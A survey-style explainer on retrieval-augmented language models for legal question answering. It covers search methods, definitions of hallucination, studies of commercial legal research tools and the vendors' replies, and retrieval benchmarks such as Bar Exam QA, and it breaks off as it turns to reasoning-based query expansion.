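# Retrieval-augmented language models in legal question answering: how retrieved statutes, precedents and past exam answers affect accuracy and hallucination

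## How a language model answers a legal question with retrieved sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. In law the collection usually holds statutes, court decisions and commentary, and sometimes old exam questions with their solutions. The method appeals to lawyers because a language model working alone has two weaknesses. Its knowledge is static, while legislatures and courts keep changing the law (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025, *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*). It also hallucinates, presenting false or unsupported statements as fact. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

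A user might ask what year a court decided a case. If the case is famous, the model probably learned the year in training. If it is obscure, the model may produce a year that merely sounds right. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system first looks the case up in a database, so the model only has to copy the year.

### From a collection of texts to an answer

The builders of a system first decide which sources to include in its collection, and the system cannot retrieve anything they leave out. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) describes a system for Japanese law that searches 8,141 laws (392,422 articles) and 30,884 summaries of court decisions. Its collection has no treaty texts, although treaties make up a sixth of the patent attorney exam that Shin used as one of the tests.

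Next, a program splits the texts into passages, often called chunks, partly because the models that index them can only accept text up to a certain length. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026) describes chunks of at most 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for models with a limit of 512. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 10%, so that a sentence at the boundary keeps some of its context. Splitting by length works badly for statutes, because a clause that opens with "subject to subsection (3)" means little without subsection (3). *StrucChunk* (2026) proposes splitting a law along its own divisions instead and starting each chunk with the headings above its provision.

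When a question comes in, the system has two common ways to search. Keyword search is the older one, and its standard formula is BM25. For every word that the question shares with a passage, BM25 adds this amount to the passage's score:

idf × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average passage length in the collection. The factor idf is larger for words that appear in fewer passages, so "optionee" counts for more than "contract". The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long passages. BM25 works well for section numbers and terms of art, but it doesn't match synonyms.

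The other way is to search by embeddings. A neural network converts each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. *StrucChunk* gives "bail" and "custody" as words that such a search should connect. Connecting them may also cause difficulty, because they belong to the same topic but mean nearly opposite things for the accused, who is released on bail but held in custody.

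Many systems run both searches and merge the results. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test built on Canadian case law, includes a setup that merges them by reciprocal rank fusion. This method usually gives each passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears on and adds the scores. A passage ranked fifth on both lists scores about 0.031, so it ranks above a passage that is first on one list and missing from the other, which scores about 0.016.

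A slower model called a reranker may then reorder the candidates. It takes the question and a passage together and scores how well they fit, which would take too long for a million passages but is practical for twenty. In *Legal-DC* (2026), the merged search returns 20 chunks and the reranker keeps five. *CanLegalRAGBench* fetches four times as many documents as it needs and keeps the best quarter.

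The top-ranked passages (the "top k") go into the model's prompt with the question and some instructions. Shin's system passes on up to ten statute articles and five case summaries. The prompt in *Legal-DC* includes an instruction to pick out the relevant chunks before answering from them. Commercial tools also have the model cite its sources, and link each citation to the document. The model can still depart from the passages, because it composes the answer from both the prompt and its training, and the two can conflict.

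### Measuring the steps separately

A wrong answer from such a system could come from the search or from the model, so researchers compare several conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model answers from its training alone. In the ordinary RAG condition, it also gets whatever the search returned. In the oracle condition, it gets the gold passages, which human annotators marked as supporting the right answer, so retrieval cannot fail. Researchers compare the closed-book and RAG results to measure what retrieval adds, and the RAG and oracle results to measure how much is lost to imperfect search. Errors that remain in the oracle condition come from the model, unless the annotators marked the wrong passage.

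The usual score for the search itself is recall at k, the share of gold passages that appear among the first k results. When a question has several gold passages, the score depends heavily on whether the search must find one or all of them. On Zheng and colleagues' questions about state housing law, BM25 put at least one gold statute in the top ten for 40.8% of questions, but all of them for only 18.3%. Recall can also understate how well a search works, because courts restate the same rule in thousands of opinions, and a search gets no credit for finding an equally good statement of the rule that no annotator marked.

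### Statutes, precedents and other authority

In law, an authority is a source that can support a legal conclusion. Authorities include statutes, which legislatures enact, and precedents, which are earlier court decisions that courts and lawyers use in later cases. A precedent's holding, the court's ruling on the point it had to decide, carries more weight than the court's other remarks.

A court must follow binding authority, which includes the statutes in force in its jurisdiction and the rulings of the courts above it. It may follow or disregard persuasive authority, such as decisions from other states, textbooks and the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The Restatement is a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, but its numbered sections look very much like a statute.

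In *Palo Alto Town & Country Village, Inc. v. BBTC Company* (Sullivan, 1974), a restaurant tenant in San Jose had mailed a letter exercising its option to extend the lease, and the landlord said the letter never arrived. Decisions from the federal Court of Claims and from Massachusetts, a leading treatise and a draft of the new Restatement all favoured the landlord, because they treated notice under an option as effective only on receipt. The California Supreme Court unanimously declined to follow them, in an opinion by Sullivan, because California's Civil Code treats an acceptance as communicated once it is sent. The tenant therefore kept the restaurant. Twenty years earlier, the same court had remarked that this part of the code covered options, but that case was decided on a different issue. Sullivan's opinion made the remark a holding. A search program that compares wording would rate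 all of these texts as good matches for a question about option notices, including those the court declined to follow.

### Exam questions as tests

Much of the evidence on legal RAG comes from exam questions, because an answer key makes them easy to mark. Zheng and colleagues use questions from the American multistate bar exam, each with an invented set of facts and four possible answers. They also use yes-or-no questions about housing law. Random guessing scores about 25% on the bar questions and 50% on the housing questions, so scores on the two are not comparable.

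Many questions on the multiple-choice paper of the Japanese bar exam contain several true/false statements. Shin's system earned 86% of the points on questions that require choosing the correct pair of statements, but only 33% on those that require judging every statement. Much of that difference probably comes from the format. If its errors are independent, a model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get all five right only about a third of the time. Shin's model is small and runs on a single graphics card. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 earned 171 of the 175 points on the 2026 paper.

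Essay questions are closer to legal work than multiple-choice questions because the candidate has to notice which issues the facts raise, state the rules and apply them without a list of options. Essays have no simple answer key, so a lawyer or another model has to mark them. Zheng and colleagues used multiple-choice questions so that a program could do the marking. Magesh and colleagues gave bar exam questions to commercial tools but checked the whole written answer by hand, which can reveal a correct choice based on a false reason.

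### A letter that arrives a day late

A problem from contract law shows how much an answer can depend on the passage that the search returns. The facts come from *Time of Acceptance* (Macneil, 1964). For $100, the owner of a farm gives an out-of-state farmer an option to buy it on or before June 30. The farmer mails an acceptance on June 30, but it arrives on July 1, and the owner refuses to sell.

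Suppose first that there had been no $100, and that the owner had written to offer the farm, asking for an answer by June 30. In common-law countries, an acceptance sent by post normally takes effect when it is posted. Bolla's *It's in the Mail* quotes Section 63 of the Restatement, which makes an acceptance operative "as soon as put out of the offeree's possession", unless the offer provides otherwise. The parties would have had a contract on June 30, and the late arrival would not matter.

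The $100 changes the result because it buys an option contract. Section 25 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) 25, 45 and 87*, defines this as a binding promise that limits the owner's power to revoke an offer. Under § 63, options are an exception to the posting rule, and the acceptance is "not operative until received by the offeror". The farmer is therefore a day late and has no contract. Macneil explains that one of the posting rule's main functions is to shorten the time in which the person making an offer can still withdraw it. The exception makes sense because someone who has paid for an option does not face that danger.

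Suppose the farmer describes the problem to a RAG system in everyday words, without using the term "option". The farmer explains that the owner took $100 and promised to sell at a fixed price if the farmer accepted by June 30. The farmer sent the acceptance letter on June 30, and it arrived on July 1.

The search might return a past exam question with nearly the same story, but about an ordinary offer, along with the official answer that posting the letter made a contract. Either kind of search could rank it first, since it shares the letter, the deadline and the late arrival with the farmer's question. The official answer is correct for the exam's facts, but a model that applied it to the farmer's question would give the farmer the wrong answer that the farm is sold.

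Or the search might return *Adams v Lindsell*, the 1818 English case from which the posting rule comes. Wool dealers offered fleeces by letter, the buyers posted their acceptance, and the dealers sold the wool to someone else before the acceptance arrived. The court found that there was a contract. The decision is real and famous, but it concerns an ordinary offer, so relying on it leads to the same mistake. One free online digest of the case wrongly reports that there was no contract and gives the losing side's argument as the judge's own words. With that digest in the prompt, a model could well tell the farmer, correctly, that there is no contract, while citing a case that decided the opposite.

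The third possibility is that the search returns § 63 with its exception, which is the passage the farmer needs. A keyword search could easily miss it, because the section uses "medium" and the offeree's "possession" where the farmer mentions a letter and the post. Even with the section in the prompt, the model must still classify a paid promise to keep an offer open as an option. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may have been trained on far more text about a general rule than about its exception, and may follow that training over the passage in the prompt. Splitting a document into passages can also separate a rule from its exception. VITA's *When acceptance becomes effective*, a page from the contracting manual of Virginia's state technology agency, lists the general rule first and the rule for options last. If the page were split between them, the passage with the general rule would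 be accurate and official but would mislead this farmer.

The answer changes again if the farm is in California. Posting the acceptance is enough there even for an option, as in the San Jose landlord's case, so § 63 is the wrong source.

### Four premises

The case for retrieval as a cure for hallucination is easy to find in the marketing of legal research tools, some of which have promised "hallucination-free" citations. Put as an argument, it needs four premises:

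1. The search finds the right source.
2. A model that has the right source answers correctly.
3. The source is good law, meaning that nobody has overruled, repealed or replaced it at the date that matters.
4. Citations let a reader catch the errors that remain.

In the farmer's problem, the search and the model can fail separately. If the search puts the exam question in the prompt, it has failed, and even a careful model can only notice that the facts differ. If the search finds § 63 but the model doesn't recognise the option, the failure is in the model's reasoning. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) similarly sorts errors into retrieval failures, reasoning failures and hallucinations. In its tests, the embedding model with the fewest retrieval errors left proportionally more errors in the generation step, probably because questions that would have failed at retrieval failed at generation instead.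 A better search engine therefore removes fewer wrong answers than its retrieval score suggests.

Whether a source is still good law is a separate question from its relevance. *Adams v Lindsell* has been good law for two centuries but is not relevant to the farmer's question. A provision that directly addresses a question is useless if the legislature repealed it last year and the collection still holds the old text.

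If the other three premises fail, the farmer has to catch the error by checking the citation. That check is least reliable when a wrong answer cites a real case. A farmer who follows the link to *Adams v Lindsell* finds a genuine decision in which a posted letter made a contract, and will probably take it as confirmation of the answer. The following sections first settle what should count as a hallucination when the cited source is real, then test the four premises in turn.

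## What counts as a hallucination when the cited source is real

People often use "hallucination" for four different kinds of error in legal answers, and retrieval helps much more with some than with others.

A model can invent a source. Magesh and colleagues asked GPT-4, without retrieval, whether Connecticut has special requirements for online dating services, and it described a section of the state's statutes that doesn't exist. Invented sources have also reached the courts, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations.

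An answer that cites a real source still contains a hallucination if it misquotes that source. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a commercial tool that searches Westlaw's legal database, described a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that made certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to excuse a late filing. The rule exists, but it has no such paragraph.

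An answer is misgrounded if it cites a real source for a point that the source doesn't support. One Westlaw answer presented *Doo v. Packwood*, a California case, as a decision against enforcing a ban on running a grocery store in a building, but that was the trial court's ruling, which the appeal court reversed. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes the same problem with the Westlaw and Lexis tools. An answer about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity cited a real case that didn't contain what the answer attributed to it.

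Finally, an answer can follow its source and still be wrong in law. In a trial run before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI which standard applies to abortion regulations under the US Constitution. It gave the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and linked to a real decision that describes that test.

A system that links every citation to a document in its database can nearly eliminate invented sources. It also makes misquotations easy to catch, because readers can open the source and check the wording. Retrieval gives much weaker protection against misgrounded citations, since the model can still misstate what the retrieved document says. Retrieval may even cause answers that are faithful to their source but wrong in law, by putting the wrong document in the prompt.

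### Grounded but wrong, correct but misgrounded

The option on the farm shows that an answer can be grounded without being correct, and the reverse. Suppose again that the farm is in California, where posting the letter made a contract. An answer that follows § 63 of the Restatement and says there is no contract is grounded but wrong. An answer that says there is a contract and cites *Adams v Lindsell* is correct but ungrounded, because that case concerned an ordinary offer, not an option. A reader who only compared each answer with its citation would therefore accept the first and reject the second.

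An answer's correctness can also change while the answer and its source stay the same. In spring 2024, Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, answered that the law in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Texas, can bar a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun. The article it cited reported that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban, so Magesh and colleagues classified the answer as a hallucination. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit, so the same answer would now be correct even though the cited article contradicts it.

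Researchers and vendors disagree about which of these failures to call hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They judge grounding as a lawyer would, so a source from the wrong jurisdiction doesn't count as support even if its wording matches the answer. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for testing RAG systems in any field, counts a claim as a hallucination only if it appears in neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage. It classifies a wrong claim that comes from a retrieved passage as "noise sensitivity" instead. The § 63 answer about the Californian farm is therefore a hallucination under the first definition but not under the second.

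*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found many invented precedents in essays. It counts invented and misquoted sources but has no category for a real case that fails to support the argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, makes the broadest proposal. It would check whether the authority cited for each important claim justifies that claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and before the relevant court. A real source that failed on any of these points would count as a hallucination.

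LexisNexis, which has advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, uses the narrowest definition, by which a citation is not a hallucination if its link works. Magesh and colleagues show that a working link guarantees little. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a working link to *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case that a different judge had decided.

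### Commercial tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues ran their main test between March and May 2024, so their results are for products that are now more than two years old. They publicly registered their 202 questions before running them, so they couldn't choose questions based on how the tools performed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 were about recent changes in the law or differences between courts, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 had a false premise. One of these was a request for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel.

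To test the marking, a further marker who hadn't seen the original marks checked 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% | 49% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 63% | 8% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% | 43% |

"Accurate" means correct and grounded. "Incomplete" covers refusals, irrelevant replies and correct answers without citations.

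All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but two of them did so partly by answering fewer questions fully. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw, 46% for Ask Practical Law AI and 47% for GPT-4. Only Lexis+ AI then looks much better than GPT-4, which had no sources. Ask Practical Law AI gave the most incomplete answers because it searches only Thomson Reuters' own articles on legal practice, which leave out most primary law.

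The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The vendors disclose little about the models and instructions inside their products, and the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless it had to, which discourages refusals. Longer answers can also contain more errors, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

To find the causes, Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents that the tool had retrieved. Many had more than one cause:

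| Share of hallucinations with this cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval led Lexis+ AI to answer a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law using a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. It also cited inapplicable authority, answering a question on bankruptcy deadlines with a case on deadlines in tax court. Westlaw's errors were more often misreadings of the source. One answer reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the passage only described an announcement by the company that ran the game.

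If these diagnoses are right, perfect retrieval would have prevented at most about half of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI and a fifth of those in Westlaw. The diagnoses are approximate because the researchers could see which documents a tool retrieved but not which parts of them reached the model.

The headline figure from Magesh and colleagues, 17% to 33% of responses, covers every false statement and every misgrounded citation, and most of the examples they print involve real sources. Later papers have sometimes misread this figure. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), for example, reports it as the share of responses with fabricated citations.

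### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the company objected, saying the study should have tested AI-Assisted Research instead. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times, but granted it after the first results came out. AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

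Thomson Reuters then published a reply by Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, which Artificial Lawyer covered in *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Dahn put the tool's accuracy at about 90% in internal tests and suggested that the researchers had used types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Two lawyers graded each answer in the internal tests, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements, but Dahn published neither the questions nor a definition of accuracy.

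The objection about question types is partly valid. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and they write that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily work. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. But the researchers were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, as vendors claimed in their marketing. A Thomson Reuters executive had said in February 2024 that retrieval cut hallucinations to nearly zero, and an accuracy of 90% doesn't support that claim either.

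LexisNexis also disputed the numbers. Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer in several countries, said the company's own data suggested a much lower rate, according to Legal Dive. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company celebrated its lead over Thomson Reuters and announced an improved second version. It also said it had promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfect answers. This concedes much of the researchers' point, because an answer can link to a real document and still have three of the four failures.

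In August 2024, Dahn suggested in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that "error" should replace "hallucination", because people take "hallucination" to mean fabrication, while customers worry at least as much about real cases that don't fit the question. Magesh and colleagues agree that the problem goes beyond fabrication, but they disagree with Dahn about the harm. Dahn considers a wrong reference in a correct answer low-risk, because a lawyer who reads the case will notice. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot. Both views depend on whether lawyers read what they cite. Dahn also accepts that even with an error rate of 1%, lawyers would have to check every answer.

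### Later tests of commercial tools

The next large test measured something different, so comparing the two sets of results can't show a trend. *VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search on 200 questions about US law. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked all the answers blind, with separate scores for accuracy and for "authoritativeness", meaning relevant and valid citations.

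The specialist tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on citations. Overall scores, which also gave a small weight to presentation, ranged from 74% to 78% for the AI products, compared with 69% for the lawyers.

An answer that reached the right conclusion with minor factual errors or misinterpretations earned two of the three available points, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that four in five answers were free of errors. Magesh and colleagues would count any factual error as a hallucination. The questions named the jurisdiction to search, which removes a common source of error. Average scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that covered several jurisdictions.

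The choice of products also limits the results. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. The published scores therefore come from companies willing to show them and do not cover Westlaw or Lexis.

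In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* still gave the 2024 rates as its evidence on commercial tools. It also mentions that a federal court that month reviewed filings whose author had taken propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. This shows that the problem still occurs, but not how often. The rate of invented citations didn't fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

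### Counting claims and counting answers

Marking an answer as a whole doesn't show whether it contains one bad sentence or ten. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) counted individual claims instead. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* introduced ClaimRAG-LAW, a set of 317 questions, with 149 in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the legal texts, and a legal expert reviewed them.

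The researchers tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods (BM25 or an embedding model called E5) with one of four language models (GPT-4, GPT-5 and two smaller open models, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B). A program split each answer into minimal factual claims and compared them with the reference answer and the retrieved passages. The researchers did not test the models without retrieval, so the results show how often these systems erred but not how retrieval affected their accuracy.

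In August 2026 they analysed the results further in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), using two rates. The claim-level rate is the share of an answer's claims that are hallucinated, averaged over all answers. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. If an answer has n claims and each has the same independent probability p of being hallucinated, the chance of at least one is:

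1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest claim-level rate on the GDPR, 1.5%, but its answers averaged 17.9 claims. The formula predicts an error in about 24% of answers, and the actual figure was 20.1%. E5 with GPT-4 had twice the claim-level rate but the same answer-level rate, because its answers averaged only 6.9 claims. A lawyer who relies on a whole answer therefore faces the same chance of an error with either system.

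The prediction is a little high because errors cluster. The 149 GDPR answers from BM25 with GPT-5 contained 51 hallucinated claims, but these were in only 30 answers, half of which had two or more. Clustering was much stronger in the weakest system on the civil code, BM25 with Llama3-8B. Its claim-level error rate was 17.9%, from which the formula predicts errors in about 70% of answers, but only 45.8% of answers contained any.

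These rates measure groundedness much more than correctness. The claim-level rates match the hallucination scores in the benchmark paper by Das and colleagues, which uses the definition from *RAGChecker*. Under that definition, a claim is not a hallucination if a retrieved passage supports it. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, about half of the claims matched the reference answer and 1.5% counted as hallucinations. Nearly all the rest, 49% of the total, had support in a retrieved passage but not in the reference answer. Many are probably true details that the reference answer left out, but a claim that applied the wrong provision would also fall into this group and not count as a hallucination.

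### Strict rates that exceed the ordinary ones

The August analysis also gives strict versions of both rates, which should count only claims that the evidence contradicts. The idea comes from Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), whose *RefChecker* compares a claim with a reference text and gives it one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the claim follows from the text, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the text, and "neutral" if the text doesn't settle the matter.

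The strict answer-level hallucination rate is higher than the ordinary one in five of the sixteen combinations of system and legal text. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, for example, the strict rate is 16.6% and the ordinary rate is 8.3%. This would be impossible if contradicted claims were a subset of hallucinated claims.

Das and colleagues don't explain this. Mistaken labels can't be the whole reason, because a claim wrongly labelled as a contradiction would raise both rates. The two rates probably rest on different comparisons. For example, a system might retrieve the general rule that a posted acceptance makes a contract and apply it to an option. A retrieved passage supports the claim, so it isn't included in the ordinary rate. If the strict rate is based on a comparison with the reference answer, which applies the exception for options, the same claim counts as a contradiction.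 This would fit the numbers, but the analysis defines a hallucinated claim as any neutral or contradictory one, so the oddity remains unexplained.

The strict rates deserve little weight anyway, because the checking program was poor at recognising contradictions. In the benchmark paper, the researchers compared the program's labels with a legal expert's. Of the contradictions the program reported, one of just under 40 was real for the GDPR (2.6% precision) and eight of 33 were real for the civil code (24.2%). It also missed most of the contradictions the expert had found.

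### False premises, user types and expert-written questions

One question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did. Retrieval may help little here, since a search can return provisions on similar duties but will seldom return a passage stating that a particular duty doesn't exist.

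The benchmark has only 13 questions of this kind, too few for firm conclusions. On the five about the civil code, BM25 with Mixtral-8x7B made an unsupported claim every time and BM25 with GPT-5 never did. Das and colleagues got better evidence by testing six of the systems on 142 more questions, written by an outside legal expert and split evenly between the two legal texts. On the GDPR, all six had higher answer-level rates for false-premise questions than for general ones. For BM25 with GPT-5, the rates were 30.8% and 15.6%. On the civil code, four of the six did worse on false-premise questions.

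Magesh and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, when the commercial tools were most accurate on false-premise questions. The difference may come from the wording, since a false premise is easier to notice in a request for a case about stealing sunlight than in an ordinary-sounding question that begins "How does GDPR require..." Magesh and colleagues also gave credit on these questions to a tool that declined to answer because it had found no relevant sources.

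People without legal training are more likely to start from a mistaken premise. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that for people who represent themselves in court, the most worrying outcome, and probably the most common, is that a model builds on their misunderstanding. The paper does not measure this.

Das and colleagues sorted their questions by type of user (citizens, civil officers and legal experts) and concluded that non-experts' questions were particularly hard. Their figures only partly support this. With BM25 and Llama3-8B on the civil code, the answer-level hallucination rate was 80% for citizens' questions and 26% for experts'. But on the GDPR, seven of the eight systems did better on citizens' questions than on experts', and BM25 with GPT-5 made no unsupported claims on the 20 citizens' questions. GPT-4 also wrote all the questions, including those labelled as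 citizens', and real citizens may describe their problems much less clearly.

The systems also ranked differently on the expert-written questions, although Das and colleagues describe the main trends as similar. BM25 with GPT-5 was the best system on the civil code, with errors in 8.3% of answers. On the expert's questions its rate was 33.8%, the same as for E5 with Llama3-8B, while E5 with GPT-4 had 8.5%. With the same language model, E5 had a lower answer-level error rate than BM25 in all six comparisons on the expert's questions, but in only three of the same six on the benchmark. One likely reason is that GPT-4 wrote the benchmark questions from the text of the laws. Keyword search handles questions that reuse a law's wording easily, but people seldom phrase their questions that way.

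## How retrieval systems misjudge which source is relevant

A search program ranks passages by how closely their words or embeddings match the question. It cannot look up which law governs the question, so its developers hope that the closest match is also the right source. To a lawyer, a source is relevant if its rule applies to the legal issue, in the right jurisdiction, to someone in the client's position. A passage can match the question closely and still fail on any of these points.

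### Similar text, different law

One question in *CanLegalRAGBench* asks what the penalty is when an ex keeps coming into the house uninvited, even after the police got involved, and how to stop it. Two of the tested systems returned a decision about police officers who had entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. That case also involves police and unwanted entry into a home, but it was the police who entered. Another system returned a case about a man who had abused and threatened his partner over four years. The relationship is similar, but the passage doesn't deal with entering a home.

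Court decisions are especially prone to this because most of their text is background. *DELTA* (2024), which proposes a way to train embedding models for case search, points out that a few key facts decide a case. An embedding that represents the whole text well may therefore do poorly at separating relevant cases from irrelevant ones.

Which facts matter also depends on the question. *LegalSearchLM* (2025) compares a defendant who made a few fake images and sold them for $20 with one who made hundreds of fake videos and earned thousands of dollars. Both committed the same crime, so either case could help a lawyer who wants to know what the crime consists of. But the two cases are very different for a lawyer who wants to predict a sentence.

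A source can also be relevant without sharing any facts with the question. *Legal RAG Bench* gives the example of *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it. Courts around the world still cite the case for points of law unrelated to snails or ginger beer.

Jurisdiction is easier to handle, because builders can label each document by jurisdiction and filter the search. For their housing questions, Zheng and colleagues searched only the statutes of the state in question. *LawCompass* (2026), a legal research system, also reorders its results so that statutes with higher legal authority come first. But a filter works only if the system identifies the right jurisdiction, and filtering by jurisdiction can't separate a rule from its exception. The posting rule and the exception that defeated the farmer's late acceptance are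 in the same section.

### Bar Exam QA and Housing Statute QA

Zheng and colleagues built two tests in which the question and the right source share few words. One, Bar Exam QA, has 1,195 questions from past official exams and 1,815 from a practice book by Barbri, a bar preparation company. The system searches 856,835 passages, mostly paragraphs from American court decisions from 2019 to 2021, plus entries from a legal encyclopedia and the right source for each question.

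The gold passages for the practice questions are the explanations in Barbri's answer key. The official questions had no explanations, so a law student looked for a source for each one. The student, who could see the correct answer, used study guides to work out which rule the question tested. The student then searched Westlaw for cases that state the rule, for example by looking for paragraphs containing both "due process" and "termination". Finally, the student chose a case and marked a short, general statement of the rule in it.

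Housing Statute QA has 6,853 yes-or-no questions and about 1.8 million statute passages. It comes from a database of eviction laws in which legally trained researchers had answered the same questions for each state and cited the statutes they relied on. Zheng and colleagues split each of the database's multiple-choice questions into several yes-or-no questions, and each new question kept all the original citations as its "gold" statutes. Some gold statutes are therefore irrelevant to their question, so the housing figures below count a search as successful if it finds at least one of the question's gold statutes.

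To measure the overlap between question and gold passage, the researchers turned each text into a list of word weights, in which rarer words count for more, and calculated the cosine between the two lists:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The score is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. It averaged 0.07 for the bar questions, 0.09 for the housing questions and 0.27 for Natural Questions, a standard test built from ordinary web searches. One question in that test is where the bowling hall of fame is located, and the gold passage repeats nearly all of the question's words.

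Two older tests of legal search, COLIEE and CLERC, also score about as high as Natural Questions. Their queries come from court opinions, which often summarise the rule of a case when they cite it. A good result on such a test is weak evidence that a system would handle a client's own account of a problem well.

The table gives recall at 10 for BM25 and four embedding models of the E5 family, from the smallest to the largest. The "expanded" columns give recall for searches that also included a statement of the legal rule written by GPT-3.5.

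| Search method | Bar exam | Bar exam, expanded | Housing | Housing, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 5.0% | 11.3% | 40.8% | 51.1% |
| E5-small | 5.3% | 10.0% | 34.4% | 42.0% |
| E5-base | 8.4% | 17.6% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| E5-large | 7.0% | 15.9% | 50.6% | 52.7% |
| E5-mistral | 15.3% | 14.0% | 65.3% | 68.8% |

BM25 missed the gold passage for 95% of bar exam questions. It reached a recall of 40% on Natural Questions, even though that collection is three times as large.

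The bar exam figures for E5-mistral can't all be right. Zheng and colleagues report its recall as 3.3% on the official questions and 11.9% on the practice questions, so the overall figure should lie between those two, but they report 15.3%. The separate figures also suggest that expansion did help this model on the official questions, where recall rose from 3.3% to 7.0%.

For every method, the official questions were much harder than the practice ones. BM25 found 0.75% of the gold passages for the official questions and 7.7% for the practice questions. The practice questions were probably easier because an answer key discusses the facts of its own question. One gold passage, for a question about a teacher fired by a private school, states the rule that the Constitution doesn't cover purely private conduct and then applies it to "the school". A lawyer with a new case has no such explanation,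 so the official questions are closer to real research. However, measured recall on the official questions is probably too low, since the student marked only one statement of each rule.

### Adding legal reasoning to the search

When clients and statutes use different words, a language model can try to translate between them. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write text about each question and added it to the search. One of their three prompts asked for a paraphrase, another for an answer with step-by-step reasoning, and the third, which they call structured reasoning, for the legal issue and the applicable rule.

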